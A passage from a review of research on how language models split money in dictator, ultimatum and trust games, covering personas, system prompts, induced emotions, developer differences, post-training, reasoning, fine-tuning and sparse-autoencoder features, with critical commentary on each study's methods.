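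## Personas, system prompts and induced emotions

Fitting a population of characters to real people, as the MobLab researchers did, requires human choices from the same game. Most researchers who use personas skip that step and simply write a character into the prompt to see how the model's choices change. Changes to the text around a game can add information, such as that the player is ruthless or the recipient is a friend, which may give a player a reason to choose differently. They can also reword the same rules, which should make no difference. Results of both kinds bear on the common inference that a model which plays a selfish character selfishly has revealed a selfish disposition of its own.

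### Ten thousand characters for each model

Ma (2024), in *Can Machines Think Like Humans?*, had ten models play the dictator game: three sizes of Llama 3.1, two sizes each of Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Phi-3, and GPT-4o. Each model played 10,000 games, and a program drew a new character for every game. Each character had attributes such as age, gender, race, income, education and job, as well as one of the 16 types from the Myers-Briggs questionnaire, which sorts people by four either-or traits, such as introvert or extravert.

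The program also randomly chose the circumstances of the game. The recipient was a friend, a stranger, or a stranger whom the dictator would meet afterwards. Both players started with the same sum, and the dictator received between 10 and 100 dollars extra. In the "give" version, the dictator could pass on any part of the extra money. In the "take" version, the dictator could also take the recipient's own money. If both start with 100 dollars and the dictator gets 100 more, taking 20 leaves the recipient with 80 and the dictator with 220.

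Most models gave either nothing or half of the extra money. People do this less often. In the meta-analysis Ma uses for comparison, 36 per cent gave nothing, 17 per cent gave half, 5 per cent gave everything and about four in ten gave some other amount.

Ma then estimated how each detail affected the share given and checked whether the effect went in the direction that human studies report. Those studies agree on a direction for 12 of the details. The totals below add up Ma's results for the ten models and an eleventh, DeepSeek-R1-70B, which served as a check.

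| Details | What varied | Effects in the human direction |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic | age, education, gender, marriage | 14 of 44 |
| Personality type | the four Myers-Briggs traits | 24 of 44 |
| Situation | friend, later meeting, taking allowed, size of the stake | 30 of 44 |

The models followed the human pattern most often when the text changed the situation and least often when it changed who the dictator was. For example, nine of the eleven gave more to a stranger they would meet later, but none showed the effect of age seen in humans. The score reflects only the direction and statistical significance of an effect, so a model that gives a friend 1 point more scores the same as one that gives 30 points more, if both differences are significant.

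Llama 3.1 405B matched people on 10 of the 12 details, and GPT-4o matched them on 2. None of GPT-4o's demographic or personality effects was significant. It had 9,561 usable games, so a lack of data doesn't explain its result. Ma suggests that developers may have trained stereotypes out of it, which would make it fairer as an assistant but worse at simulating people. Ma did not test this. The weakest models are harder to judge because Ma dropped every game in which a model got the players' payoffs wrong. This left Qwen2.5-7B with only 535 games, too few to detect small effects reliably.

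Asking the models to predict what a person with a given profile would do, instead of asking them to play as that person, helped little. With this prompt, GPT-4o matched people on 4 details. The journal version, Ma (2026), still concludes that a human identity alone does not produce human-like choices. Every game had a persona, so the data don't show how much the models would have given without one.

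### Eight system prompts and no persona

In *Benevolent Dictators?*, Einwiller, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2025) varied the prompt text without giving the models a persona. They tested DeepSeek-V3, Claude 3 Haiku, Grok 3 mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash, GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3 70B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mixtral 8x7B. In the standard set-up, each model had 10 dollars to divide with "a participant". The system prompt, which is text that a developer places before the user's message to set the model's general behavior, was "You are a helpful assistant."

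The researchers wrote ten neutral versions of the instructions by hand and ran each one ten times at a temperature of 1, which gave up to 100 replies per model and setting. They then changed one thing at a time, using eight system prompts, eight amounts and eight units, including several currencies, litres of water and kilograms of rice.

Most models split the money evenly most of the time. When they didn't, they usually gave away more than half, and Grok, Gemini and Llama often gave away most of the money. Qwen2.5-7B was the exception and kept more for itself than the others did.

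Switching between an empty system prompt and a short one barely mattered, except for Mixtral. The long system prompts that companies write for their chat products sometimes had a large effect, although they weren't written for dividing 10 dollars. DeepSeek's prompt made DeepSeek, Gemini, GPT-4.1 mini and Llama markedly more generous, and Grok's did the same to Gemini, GPT-4.1 mini and Llama. Claude's had little effect on any model. However, Einwiller and colleagues also list Llama among the models whose splits did not change significantly, and write that DeepSeek hardly ever left the even split. They present the results as plots, without averages that would resolve these inconsistencies.

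Gemini was the least consistent. Small changes in wording, amount or unit altered how much it kept. It gave away a larger share of larger sums, whereas people tend to give away a smaller share. It was also far more generous when the currency was written as "BTC" than as "Bitcoin". A player may have a reason to divide water differently from dollars, but not BTC differently from Bitcoin, since they are the same currency.

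The plots pool ten runs of each of the ten versions of the instructions. A wide spread could therefore mean that a model's answers vary between runs of the same version, or that they are consistent within each version but differ between versions. Each model extracted the final split from its own reply, and the researchers dropped refusals and malformed answers.

### Five grades of ruthlessness

A persona can also describe what the game measures. *When Artificial Minds Negotiate* (Ferraz, Olah and colleagues, 2025) bases its personas on the "dark factor" of personality, which psychologists define as the common core of traits such as narcissism and psychopathy, a readiness to put one's own gain first at other people's expense. The five personas range from a character who rarely harms others and puts fairness above personal gain to one who pursues its own interests ruthlessly and may enjoy other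 people's suffering.

Seventeen open models played an ultimatum game over 40 euros. They had between 1 and 20 billion parameters and included versions of Llama, Gemma, Qwen, DeepSeek and Mistral. The proposer could offer 20 euros or 8, and the responder always faced the offer of 8. Each model answered 1,000 times per description in each role, at temperatures of both 0.2 and 0.8. Ferraz and colleagues compared the models with 4,166 people who had made the same choices and filled in a questionnaire that measures the dark factor.

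The table gives the averages over all 17 models. The acceptance rate for level 2 is calculated from the overall average of 80 per cent.

| Persona | Proposers who offered an even split | Responders who accepted 8 of 40 euros |
|---|---|---|
| 1, least selfish | 91% | 69% |
| 2 | 77% | 78% |
| 3 | 42% | 92% |
| 4 | 18% | 86% |
| 5, most selfish | 17% | 75% |

Among people, even splits fell from 90 per cent in the group with the lowest scores to 34 per cent in the group with the highest. The models' proposals thus changed in the same direction as people's, but more steeply. The responders were nothing like people. Human acceptance fell by 76 points from the lowest scores to the highest, because people high in the dark factor are quicker to retaliate. The models' acceptance rose and then fell, and ended slightly higher than it began. (In their introduction, Ferraz and colleagues describe the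 human result the other way round, and their hypothesis about responders follows that description.)

The models' selfish offers were also profitable. With 80 per cent of responders accepting, a proposer who kept 32 euros would earn 25.60 on average, compared with 20 for an even split. Even with the least selfish responders, who accepted 69 per cent of the time, a selfish proposer would average about 22 euros.

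These averages hide large differences between models. Across all five personas, Gemma 3 1B offered an even split in 2 per cent of games and DeepSeek 1.5B in 94 per cent. Five responders accepted every time, with every persona. Persona accounted for 37 per cent of the variation in proposers' choices but only 4 per cent of the variation in responders' choices, where the model accounted for 42 per cent.

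The journal version, *When artificial minds negotiate* (2026), adds GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.1, with 200 replies per model in each role. Both models always offered an even split at levels 1 and 2 and never did at levels 3 to 5. The third description is of someone who balances self-interest against the interests of others, so it is strange that the models chose an 80 to 20 split every time. GPT-5.1 accepted the 8 euros at every level.

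Ferraz and colleagues argue that a persona matters more when the situation is ambiguous. A proposer has to guess what the responder will do, whereas a responder only has to compare 8 euros with nothing. To test the effect of wording, they gave five of the models stronger persona descriptions that spelled out what each character would think about the offer. The most selfish responder was told that taking 8 euros is objectively better than taking nothing, and the least selfish was told that leaving greed unpunished encourages more of it.

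With the original descriptions, these five models accepted less often when given more selfish personas. The average correlation was −0.29, close to the human −0.31. With the stronger descriptions, the correlation was +0.46, and all five models moved further from the human acceptance rates. The stronger descriptions included the researchers' theory of how selfish people respond, and the models' responses matched that theory, although real selfish people do the opposite.

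The models also had to justify their choices, and the justifications changed with the persona even where the choices did not. The word "fairness" appeared in 89 per cent of justifications at level 1 and 9 per cent at level 5. Ferraz and colleagues conclude that the persona affected the responders' reasoning but not their behaviour. However, the prompt asked for the decision before the justification. A model that does not reason beforehand has already chosen when it starts to explain, so its justification shows how well it can explain a choice in character but is weak evidence of how it chose.

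### Sad and disgusted players

People refuse more unfair offers when they are sad or disgusted, even if the cause has nothing to do with the game, and some studies find that sad people give more as dictators. Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, tested whether the same holds for models. They used two sizes of Qwen3 (each with reasoning on and off), two sizes of Llama 3.1, and two versions of Olmo 3 7B, one of which reasons before it answers.

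The researchers induced emotions either by prompting the model to take on a feeling or by adding a steering vector while it wrote its answer, with the prompt unchanged. A steering vector is a direction in the model's internal activity that corresponds to an emotion.

In the ultimatum game, the model was the responder. The pies ranged from 5 to 15 dollars, and the offers covered every whole-dollar amount below half the pie, for a total of 47 different offers, each in several wordings. In the dictator game, the model chose how many whole dollars to give from pies of the same sizes.

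Sadness and disgust raised the rejection rate in most models. The clearest exception was the post-trained Olmo model that does not reason. Sadness also raised dictators' gifts in all the reasoning models, however the researchers induced it. Without reasoning, the effects on giving were weaker and less consistent. In terms of the fairness formula, sadness mostly made the reasoning models act as if both their envy and their guilt had grown.

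The size of these shifts is harder to interpret. Tak and colleagues report them as Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the spread of the answers. Because a model's answers often vary little, a shift of a few cents can produce a large g. The rejection rate is also an average over all 47 offers, so a rise doesn't show whether a model has begun to refuse 1 dollar of 10 or 4 dollars of 10. Some of the wordings added an instruction to maximise the payoff, which is new information and should have had its own column.

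The difference between prompting an emotion and inducing it with a steering vector matters for the question of dispositions. When the emotion came from the prompt, the models reasoned about it as a requirement. In the paper's illustration, a frightened model turns down a gamble "since the user wants me to show fear". In gambling tasks with Qwen3-4B, even a prompt for mild fear made the model stop gambling almost entirely. The steering vector gave the model no instruction to follow. It gave the model's reasoning an emotional tone and made it more cautious by degrees, while the model still took account of the odds. Instruction-following can fully explain the prompt's effects but not the vector's, which were smaller and less reliable.

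Even the vector's effects could come from text the model was trained on. Tak and colleagues suggest that the results for the ultimatum game are so consistent because the game is famous and its emotional effects are well documented in the training data. Consistent with this, the models often failed to reproduce a less famous finding, that angry people allocate less to welfare recipients. Anger often made the models allocate more. The researchers' own explanation is that the study's version of anger may include moral outrage on behalf of the poor.

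### Comparing the two kinds of change

Converting the proposals in the dark personality study into offer shares makes it possible to compare these experiments with earlier ones. A proposer who chooses the even split with probability p offers 20 + 30p per cent of the pie on average. The least selfish persona offered 47 per cent on average and the most selfish 25, a difference of 22 points out of a possible 30.

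| Change | New information? | Effect on the average ultimatum offer, in points of the pie |
|---|---|---|
| Least to most selfish persona, 17 open models (Ferraz and colleagues) | yes | down 22 |
| The same, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.1 | yes | down 30 |
| Repeating the request to answer as a human, ten models (Polachek and colleagues) | no | between down 7 and up 30 |
| New layout or order of options, same rules (Bin Tareaf) | no | 0 in three models, 48 and 49 in two others |
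| Temperature of 0.8 instead of 0.2, 17 open models (Ferraz and colleagues) | no | less than 0.1 |

In some models, describing a ruthless person has little more effect than changing the layout of the prompt. Personas and neutral changes differ more reliably in the direction of their effects. More selfish personas made all 17 open models propose fewer even splits, though in the weakest case the correlation was only −0.04. Neutral changes made some models propose more even splits and others fewer, and had no effect on the rest.

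A measured persona effect may partly reflect the wording of the prompt. Suppose a model offers 45 per cent as a kind character and 30 per cent as a greedy one, but neutral rewordings of the same rules move its offers between 28 and 50 per cent. The 15-point persona effect is then smaller than the effect of wording, and a second greedy description might remove it. Ferraz and colleagues used one description per level in their main experiment and acknowledge that its particular wording may have affected the results. Einwiller and colleagues used ten neutral wordings but no personas. An experiment that combined several descriptions of each character with several neutral versions of the rules would show how much of the shift is due to the character.

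### Which behaviour remains without the persona

GPT-5.1 offered an even split in every reply when asked to play a considerate person, and 20 per cent in every reply when asked to play a ruthless one. A simpler explanation than two opposite dispositions is that the model can work out what each character would do and does it when asked. Ferraz and colleagues take a similar view in their discussion paper, where they call the patterns "prompt-driven regularities". The test measures what a model is willing and able to act out, so its own tendencies have to be measured in another way. Safety researchers may still care about the result, since a model that will play a ruthless negotiator on request can do harm in that role.

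Ferraz and colleagues also ran the game without personas, collecting 1,000 replies per model, role and temperature and telling the models to use their default reasoning and not to adopt a role or values. The journal version doesn't report what the models chose in this control. The figures it labels as their baseline, 49 per cent even splits and 80 per cent acceptance, are averages over the five personas. Comparing that 49 per cent with the 81 per cent of people who offered an even split is therefore weak evidence of whether models are more selfish than people. The models' average gives every persona level equal weight, while the human average is so close to that of the lowest scorers that most of the people must have scored low.

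Einwiller and colleagues provide the missing baseline for the dictator game. Without a persona, most of the eight models gave half, whether the system prompt was empty or short. Newer models gave similar amounts in other studies without personas. GPT-4o, for example, gave 50 dollars out of 100 in every run. But models may behave differently in chat products than through a developer's programming interface, because chat products add a long system prompt, and such a prompt was enough to raise the gift for several models.

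*Assessing Social Alignment* (2024) reports responders' acceptance rates with no personality specified. GPT-3.5 refused more often than people do at every offer except zero. GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet accepted more often than people. GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3 70B came closer to human rates overall, but they switched from mostly refusing to mostly accepting more abruptly than people do as offers rose. Responders' default behavior thus differs from model to model, which fits the dark personality study's finding that the model mattered ten times as much as the persona for responders.

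A choice that stays the same under every persona is better evidence of a disposition than one that changes with the persona. GPT-5.1 and five of the open models accepted 8 euros out of 40 (20 per cent) under every persona, including one that enjoys other people's suffering and might be expected to retaliate. But the test used only one offer. A model whose minimum acceptable offer ranged from 2 per cent of the total as a selfish character to 18 per cent as a fair one would also have accepted 20 per cent every time. Repeating the test with offers of 1, 2 and 4 euros would show whether these models ignore the persona as responders or whether 8 euros was enough for every character.

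## Developers, model generations and post-training

In the dark personality experiment, a responder's choice depended far more on which model was playing than on the character in the prompt. Developers differ in their training text, model sizes and post-training, so models from one developer might bargain alike. It is easy to check whether they do, but only an experiment that changes one model's training can show that training is the cause.

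### Offers and demands by developer

In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Felipe Affonso had 25 models from seven developers play 38 games, for a total of 51,906 trials. Sixteen of the models, most of them small and cheap, played one another, copies of themselves and fixed programs, with five trials per pairing. The other nine models, which were more capable and included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, played only the fixed programs, with one trial per pairing.

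Anthropic's six models offered 40 to 50 per cent of the pie in the ultimatum game, at or above the human average of 40. In the Nash demand game, they demanded 32 to 41 per cent for themselves. These cautious demands can be wasteful, since two players who each demand 36 per cent leave 28 per cent unclaimed. OpenAI's newest models offered less and demanded more, but Affonso does not name them or give their figures.

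These offers are not quite comparable with the human average. Most of the games lasted ten rounds against the same opponent, apparently including the ultimatum game, which Affonso does not list among the exceptions. A responder who refuses in the first round may get better offers later, so a proposer has more reason to be generous than in a single game. The demands of the more capable models are also harder to interpret, because a model's best demand depends on what the fixed program it plays against demands.

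The most capable models also played far fewer trials. Claude Opus 4.6 played 449, about 12 per game, while the small Claude Haiku 4.5 played 3,781, about 100 per game. The study measured how often responders rejected offers, but neither the paper nor its supplement reports these rates, so the published comparison between developers covers only what models offer and demand.

Other experiments rank the developers differently. In Polachek and colleagues' experiment, the model they list as GPT-5.1 offered more than either of Anthropic's models. But GPT-5 mini was the least generous of the six models Araujo and Uhlig tested, which fits the order Affonso reports. Whether OpenAI's models look more or less generous than Anthropic's can therefore depend on which models are tested and what the instructions recommend.

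### Cooperative models and their demands

Ten of the 38 games measured cooperation, most of them versions of the prisoner's dilemma or public goods games. Cooperation rates ranged from 1.5 per cent for GPT-5 nano to 71.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6. In bargaining games between models, average demands stayed between 32 and 51 per cent of the pie, whatever the cooperation rate. Affonso concludes that cooperation and toughness in bargaining are separate traits.

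The evidence for this is weaker than it looks. The paper reports demands of this kind only for the sixteen models that played one another, and the most cooperative of those, Gemini 3 Flash, cooperated 57 per cent of the time. The four models that cooperated about 70 per cent of the time, all from Anthropic, never faced another model. Across developers, cooperation and low demands may go together, since Anthropic's larger models cooperated most and its models' demands were near the bottom of the range. A correlation between cooperation and demands over all 25 models would help to settle the question, but the paper doesn't include one.

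Cooperation fell from 50 per cent in GPT-4o mini to 1.5 per cent in GPT-5 nano, but rose from 8 per cent in Gemini 2.0 Flash to 57 per cent in Gemini 3 Flash. Affonso does not report how offers or demands changed between generations, so bargaining may have changed less, or in other directions. In Polachek and colleagues' experiment, the average offers made by OpenAI's models rose from GPT-4 to GPT-4o and again to GPT-5.1.

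### How much a developer's name explains

Affonso calls the developer the main predictor of how cooperative a model is. In the published rates, the developer accounts for about 40 per cent of the variation between the 25 models. That figure is inflated because three of the seven developers supplied only one model each, and a lone model always matches its developer's average exactly. Randomly reassigning the developers' names among the models would still account for 25 per cent of the variation on average.

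Models from the same developer also differ a good deal. OpenAI's models cooperated between 1.5 and 54 per cent of the time, and Anthropic's small Haiku 4.5 cooperated 40 per cent of the time, compared with about 70 per cent for its larger models. Some of the gap between small and large models could come from their opponents, because the large ones never played against a model that might take advantage of them.

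Models from the same developer can also be compared by the text they wrote while deciding. Anthropic's models wrote alike, and they used words such as "fairness" two to three times as often as other developers' models. When Affonso excluded Anthropic's models, two models from the same developer wrote no more alike than two from different developers. Writing about fairness more often does not necessarily mean that a model makes fairer offers.

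Affonso suspects that the cause is constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of training a model to follow a written list of principles, but concedes that the data cannot identify a cause. Anthropic's models probably share much else, including a lot of their training text. To isolate the effect of training, a researcher has to give the same choices to two versions of one model that differ only in their training.

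### Before and after post-training

In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) compared base and post-trained versions of models from three open families, Qwen3, Llama 3 and Olmo 3. They tested both versions on Psych-201, a collection of transcripts from hundreds of behavioural experiments with 208,021 participants, and measured how much probability each model gave to what each participant actually did.

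Base models predicted people's behavior better than their post-trained versions in almost every comparison. Training a model to follow instructions worsened its predictions by 0.11 standard deviations on average, and training it to reason worsened them by 0.14. These effects are small, but in the Qwen family the loss from instruction training grew from 0.02 standard deviations in Qwen2 to 0.04 in Qwen2.5, 0.13 in Qwen3 and 0.16 in Qwen3.5, while the base models improved with each generation.

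Part of the loss could come from the post-trained model giving less varied answers. If that were the only change, its most likely answer would still match the human choice as often as the base model's did. Binz and colleagues found that it matched less often, so post-training had also changed some of the most likely answers.

The main text of the paper mentions no ultimatum or dictator games, so the result bears on bargaining only indirectly. It also doesn't show whether post-training makes models more or less generous. A base model that spreads its probability over gifts of nothing, 30 per cent and 50 per cent would predict human dictators fairly well. A post-trained version would predict them worse whether it always gave half or always gave nothing. Araujo and Uhlig's suspicion that post-training makes models too generous therefore remains untested. Gu's idea that post-training brings models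 closer to human norms looks less likely, at least for human behaviour in general.

Post-training does not have to make a model less like people. Centaur, a model trained on human choices, predicted people better than its base model by 0.28 standard deviations on tasks it had not seen. What the training rewards seems to matter more than whether a model is trained further. Developers reward helpful and correct answers, which people in experiments don't necessarily give.

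### What reasoning does to giving

Many newer models go through another kind of post-training, which teaches them to write out long reasoning before they answer. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) compared models with and without reasoning in five families. Its title comes from a study by David Rand and colleagues, which found that people who decided quickly shared more than those who took their time.

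Each model played three cooperation games, including the dictator game, and three punishment games, including the ultimatum game, 100 times each. In the ultimatum game, the model was the responder and named its minimum acceptable offer. All the prompts described "future interaction" as uncertain, so a model could have given points in the hope of getting something back.

In the other two punishment games, a player could give up 6 points to take 30 from someone else. In one, the player had given a partner 50 points and received nothing in return. In the other, the player was a bystander after one participant had taken points from another. The table gives each figure first without reasoning, then with it.

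| Models compared | Gift as dictator | Minimum acceptable offer | Punished an ungenerous partner | Punished as a bystander |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, o1 | 50%, 42% | 10%, 7% | 13%, 4% | 98%, 59% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, Flash Thinking | 47%, 30% | 9%, 8% | 100%, 74% | 100%, 81% |
| DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 | 49%, 28% | 10%, 22% | 90%, 79% | 95%, 100% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking off and on | 41%, 32% | 20%, 22% | 92%, 74% | 97%, 100% |
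| Qwen3-30B, thinking off and on | 50%, 10% | 28%, 21% | 96%, 57% | 100%, 59% |

Reasoning lowered gifts in all five model families. Li and Shirado describe this as greed, but it also moved every model's average closer to the human average of 28 per cent. DeepSeek-R1 matched the human average almost exactly. Qwen3-30B went from 50 per cent without reasoning to 10 per cent with it, which is below the human average but slightly closer to it.

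Models whose average gift is close to the human average can distribute their gifts differently. OpenAI's o1 gave nothing in 16 per cent of trials, and its published mean and spread are consistent with it giving exactly half in the rest. DeepSeek-R1's gifts were nearly all close to its average of 28, whereas human gifts peak at nothing and half.

The same DeepSeek model gave almost nothing in Polachek and colleagues' experiment, where the instructions recommended giving little. Reasoning seems to make a model more likely to follow such advice, or to decide on its own to give little, but this model's results of 28 per cent and near zero are too far apart to treat either as its default.

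Reasoning had a less consistent effect on punishment than on giving. All five reasoning models were less willing to punish a partner who had given them nothing. As bystanders, o1, Gemini and Qwen punished less, while DeepSeek-R1 and Claude punished slightly more. Minimum acceptable offers moved in the same direction as bystander punishment for each model, though Gemini's drop was not significant. The abstract's claim that reasoning models "consistently reduce cooperation and norm enforcement" therefore holds for giving but not for refusing offers.

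All ten minimum acceptable offers, from 7 to 28 per cent, were also below the average of 35 per cent that students on MobLab named. These models would be easier to exploit than people, with or without reasoning. The figures depend on the wording of the prompt too. GPT-4o named 10 per cent on average here, but 1 per cent in every run by Wang and colleagues.

### Reasoning as a mode and reasoning as training

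GPT-4o and o1 came out seven months apart and may differ in many ways besides reasoning, though Li and Shirado assume that two models from one family share most of their training. The comparison is more reliable for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Qwen3-30B, because the researchers changed only whether thinking mode was on. Thinking lowered gifts by 9 points in Claude and 40 in Qwen. It raised the minimum acceptable offer by 2 points in Claude and lowered it by 6 in Qwen. This is strong evidence that reasoning before answering reduces giving, but not that it has a general effect on refusals.

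In a further experiment that changed only the prompt, GPT-4o contributed in 96 per cent of public goods game trials when it answered directly, and in 33 per cent when it first had to write 15 steps of reasoning. Asking it to reflect on its first answer and reply again cut contributions by 58 per cent. Li and Shirado did not test these prompts in the dictator or ultimatum game, and had no model play the proposer. A proposer that reasons might offer less for the same reason that a dictator gives less, or it might offer more because it considers the chance of a refusal.

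Reasoning did not always reduce cooperation. In Affonso's cooperation games, Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 40 per cent of the time without thinking and 39 per cent with it, while Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated 29 per cent of the time without thinking and 27 per cent with it. DeepSeek-R1 cooperated 37 per cent of the time, compared with 31 per cent for DeepSeek-V3. The prompts stated how many rounds the model would play with the same player, usually ten, so a model that thought ahead could see a reason to cooperate. In a dictator game, where the giver can expect nothing in return, thinking ahead leads to a smaller gift.

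In the preprint, Li and Shirado propose that models give freely because developers train them on human feedback, which rewards considerate answers. They suggest that models become greedy when they reason because reasoning methods grew out of programs for games such as poker, in which one player's gain is another's loss. The published version drops the claim about human feedback and keeps a milder form of the one about competition.

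The second half may have a simpler explanation. Developers train models to reason using problems that have a correct answer, and if a model treats the dictator game as a problem of maximising points, the correct answer is to give nothing. Neither explanation has been tested directly, since Li and Shirado did not use base models or vary how a model learned to reason.

### Fine-tuning on computed choices

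Lu and colleagues, who had fitted envy and guilt weights to GPT-4o, also fine-tuned it, which means they trained the finished model a little further. They made two versions, each with 400 examples. One was meant to act only to increase its own points, and the other was meant to act morally.

Every training example was a prisoner's dilemma in which one player moves first and the other responds, with payoffs drawn at random between 0 and 100. The researchers calculated the best choice for a player with the intended preferences and wrote out the reasoning as the answer for the model to learn. In one example, each player gets 81 if both cooperate and 38 if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 90 and the other gets 34.

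The examples assume that other players behave as people did in an earlier experiment, where 28 per cent returned cooperation and 11 per cent cooperated after a defection. Cooperating first is worth 0.28 × 81 + 0.72 × 34 = 47.2 points on average, and defecting first is worth 0.11 × 90 + 0.89 × 38 = 43.7. The self-interested player therefore cooperates when moving first. When moving second, it defects, because defecting against a player who cooperated earns 90 points and cooperating earns 81.

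The moral player puts half its weight on this expected payoff and half on the payoff it would get if the other player followed the same strategy as itself. Written as a formula, with E for the expected payoff and K for the payoff if everyone acted alike, its utility is

U = 0.5 × E + 0.5 × K.

Lu and colleagues chose the payoffs in four-fifths of the examples so that the intended preferences led to a different choice than other plausible preferences, such as altruism. The payoffs in the remaining examples were random.

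### How the fine-tuned versions bargained

The training included no ultimatum game, but Lu and colleagues tested both versions on one afterwards. It was the game the original GPT-4o had played, in which the proposer chose between an equal and an unequal split of 100 points, and each player received 10 points if the responder refused. The table shows how often the responder accepted the unequal split, by the number of points it would receive.

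| Responder's points | People | GPT-4o | GPT-4o trained on self-interest | GPT-4o trained on morality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 96% | 100% | 100% | 67% |
| 35 | 96% | 100% | 100% | 72% |
| 30 | 96% | 100% | 96% | 66% |
| 25 | 90% | 100% | 24% | 60% |
| 20 | 88% | 96% | 14% | 26% |
| 15 | 81% | 54% | 0% | 2% |

A responder who cared only about points would accept every offer in the table, since even the worst gives 15 points and a refusal gives 10. GPT-4o trained on self-interest refused 25 points in three trials out of four and always refused 15. The training made it a tougher responder than people are, and it earned fewer points than the original model.

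The moral version also departed from its theory. According to Lu and colleagues, a player with those preferences proposes the unequal split and accepts any offer. If everyone proposes a 70 to 30 split and everyone accepts, a player who is equally likely to be proposer or responder receives 50 on average, the same as with an equal split. The trained model instead always proposed the equal split and accepted the unequal one in about half of all trials.

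The self-interested version also always proposed the equal split, which makes sense only given its own prediction of how responders would behave. It predicted that they would accept an offer of 15 points 31 per cent of the time, so making that offer would earn it an average of 0.31 × 85 + 0.69 × 10 = 33 points, less than the 50 from an equal split. Human responders in the same game accepted 81 per cent of the time, and against them the offer would have earned about 71. The original GPT-4o predicted a similar acceptance rate for this split, 36 per cent, but its predictions for most other splits were considerably higher than the trained version's.

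Two features of the training might explain the refusals. The model learned from the examples to answer a defection with a defection, which earned more points in the prisoner's dilemma, and it may have applied this to an unfriendly offer without checking the points. The examples also showed the full calculation before each answer, but the tests allowed only 20 characters for a reply if they kept the format used for the original GPT-4o. The model might accept the 15 points if it could write out its reasoning.

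The fitted weights do not reflect this behavior, much as with the original GPT-4o. After self-interest training, the envy weight was about zero, although the model refused many offers as responder.

The experiment is much stronger evidence of cause and effect than a comparison between developers. All three versions began as the same GPT-4o and played the same games under the same conditions, so the extra training caused the differences in the table. Training on 400 examples of a different game turned a responder that nearly always accepted 25 points into one that usually refused them, but the model's bargaining did not change in the way that the preferences behind the examples prescribe. Prompting GPT-4o to be self-interested or moral had less effect, and it cooperated at a high rate in both cases.

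### Training on descriptions of users

A developer could also change how a model treats people without training it on any choices. In *Social Priors*, Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026) fine-tuned copies of Qwen3-32B on invented news articles, research papers, blog posts and forum threads about the people who use AI assistants. They wrote four sets of about 12,000 documents, based on the same 1,625 situations and differing only in the users' motives. In one set, users mostly wanted to help others, and in another they mostly wanted to exploit them. The other two described users with ordinary self-interest and users who just wanted to finish a task.

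The copies then played a trust game. The model has $10 and can send any part of it to another player. The amount sent triples, and the other player decides how much to send back. With no record of the other player's behaviour, the copy trained on helpful users sent more to people than the copy trained on exploitative users, and expected more in return. When given a record of ten exchanges in which the other player had returned little, the copy trained on helpful users still sent $4.30, while the other copy sent 8 cents.

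A player in a trust game may send money out of generosity or because they expect to get more back. To isolate generosity, Kumar and colleagues used a dictator game in which the gift still tripled but the recipient could return nothing. The copies trained on helpful users gave more on average to a user of AI assistants. But the researchers trained each copy three times from different random starting points, and the gifts of the copies trained on exploitative users varied considerably between runs, so the effect on pure giving is less certain than the effect on trust.

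When they had no record to go on, both copies sent more in the trust game than the original Qwen3-32B, even the one trained on documents about exploitative users. Further training on either kind of document evidently raised the amount sent, and a simple before-and-after comparison would have attributed that increase to the descriptions of users. Lu and colleagues did not train a neutral version of GPT-4o, so some behavior their two versions share, such as always proposing the equal split, may come from fine-tuning in general.

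The results partly carry over to another model. The original Olmo 3.1 32B sent an unfamiliar person $2.30. After the same training, it sent $3.40 if the documents were about helpful users and $1.10 if they were about exploitative ones, so in this case the two sets of documents moved the model in opposite directions.

The gifts in the dictator game are not comparable with the human average of 28 per cent, because the recipient gets three dollars for each dollar given. A dictator with 10 dollars can equalise the payoffs by giving 2.50, which reaches the recipient as 7.50. Giving half, the fair choice in the ordinary game, would leave the dictator with 5 dollars and the recipient with 15.

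## Changing giving by altering a model's internal activity

Fine-tuning changes a model permanently, but researchers can also temporarily alter the numbers a model computes while it reads a prompt. Zhang and colleagues did this with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a post-trained model with 8 billion parameters, to find which parts of its computation produce generous or selfish gifts in the dictator game. Prompting can show that a model gives less when told to be selfish, and changing one part of the computation can also show whether that part caused the difference and whether it affects ultimatum offers and refusals too.

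### What a sparse autoencoder does

Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct processes text in 32 steps, or layers. After each layer, it holds a list of 4,096 numbers for every token in the prompt. These lists are the model's internal activity. They are hard to interpret because one concept is usually spread over many numbers, and each number helps represent many concepts.

A sparse autoencoder is a second, much simpler network that rewrites such a list in a more readable form. It has a large dictionary of patterns, called features, and learns to rebuild each list by adding up a few of them in the right amounts. It is an "autoencoder" because it learns to reproduce its own input, and "sparse" because it uses only a few features at a time. If h is the list of numbers, the network finds

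h ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + a₃d₃ + … + b,

where each d is the pattern of one feature, each a is that feature's activation (how strongly it is present), and b is a constant. Almost all the activations are zero. Zhang and colleagues used ready-made autoencoders from an open-source toolkit, OpenSAE. They have 64 features for each of the 4,096 numbers, which comes to about 262,000 per layer and 8.4 million in all.

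People can often recognise what a single feature stands for. For example, one feature in layer 23 makes the model more likely to write "split" or "50", and one in layer 24 makes it more likely to write "hate" or "hatred".

### From two prompts to 2,048 features

The two prompts asked for a whole number of dollars out of 100 and differed only in calling the decision-maker "generous" or "selfish". The researchers averaged the amounts in the ten most likely next tokens, weighted by probability. The average gift was 49.1 per cent with "generous", 22.1 per cent with "selfish" and 46.4 per cent with neither word, so the model gave almost as much by default as it did with "generous".

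The researchers then subtracted the model's activity under the selfish prompt from its activity under the generous one and measured how far each feature's pattern pointed along the difference. They used eight variants of the prompt pair to exclude features that react to one particular wording. Some variants changed the sum to 20, 70 or 128 dollars, and others replaced "selfish" with "egoistic" or reworded the task. The researchers kept only features that were active in every pair and always pointed the same way. From these they selected the 2,048 that contributed most, about one in 4,000 of all the features. Most of them are in the middle layers.

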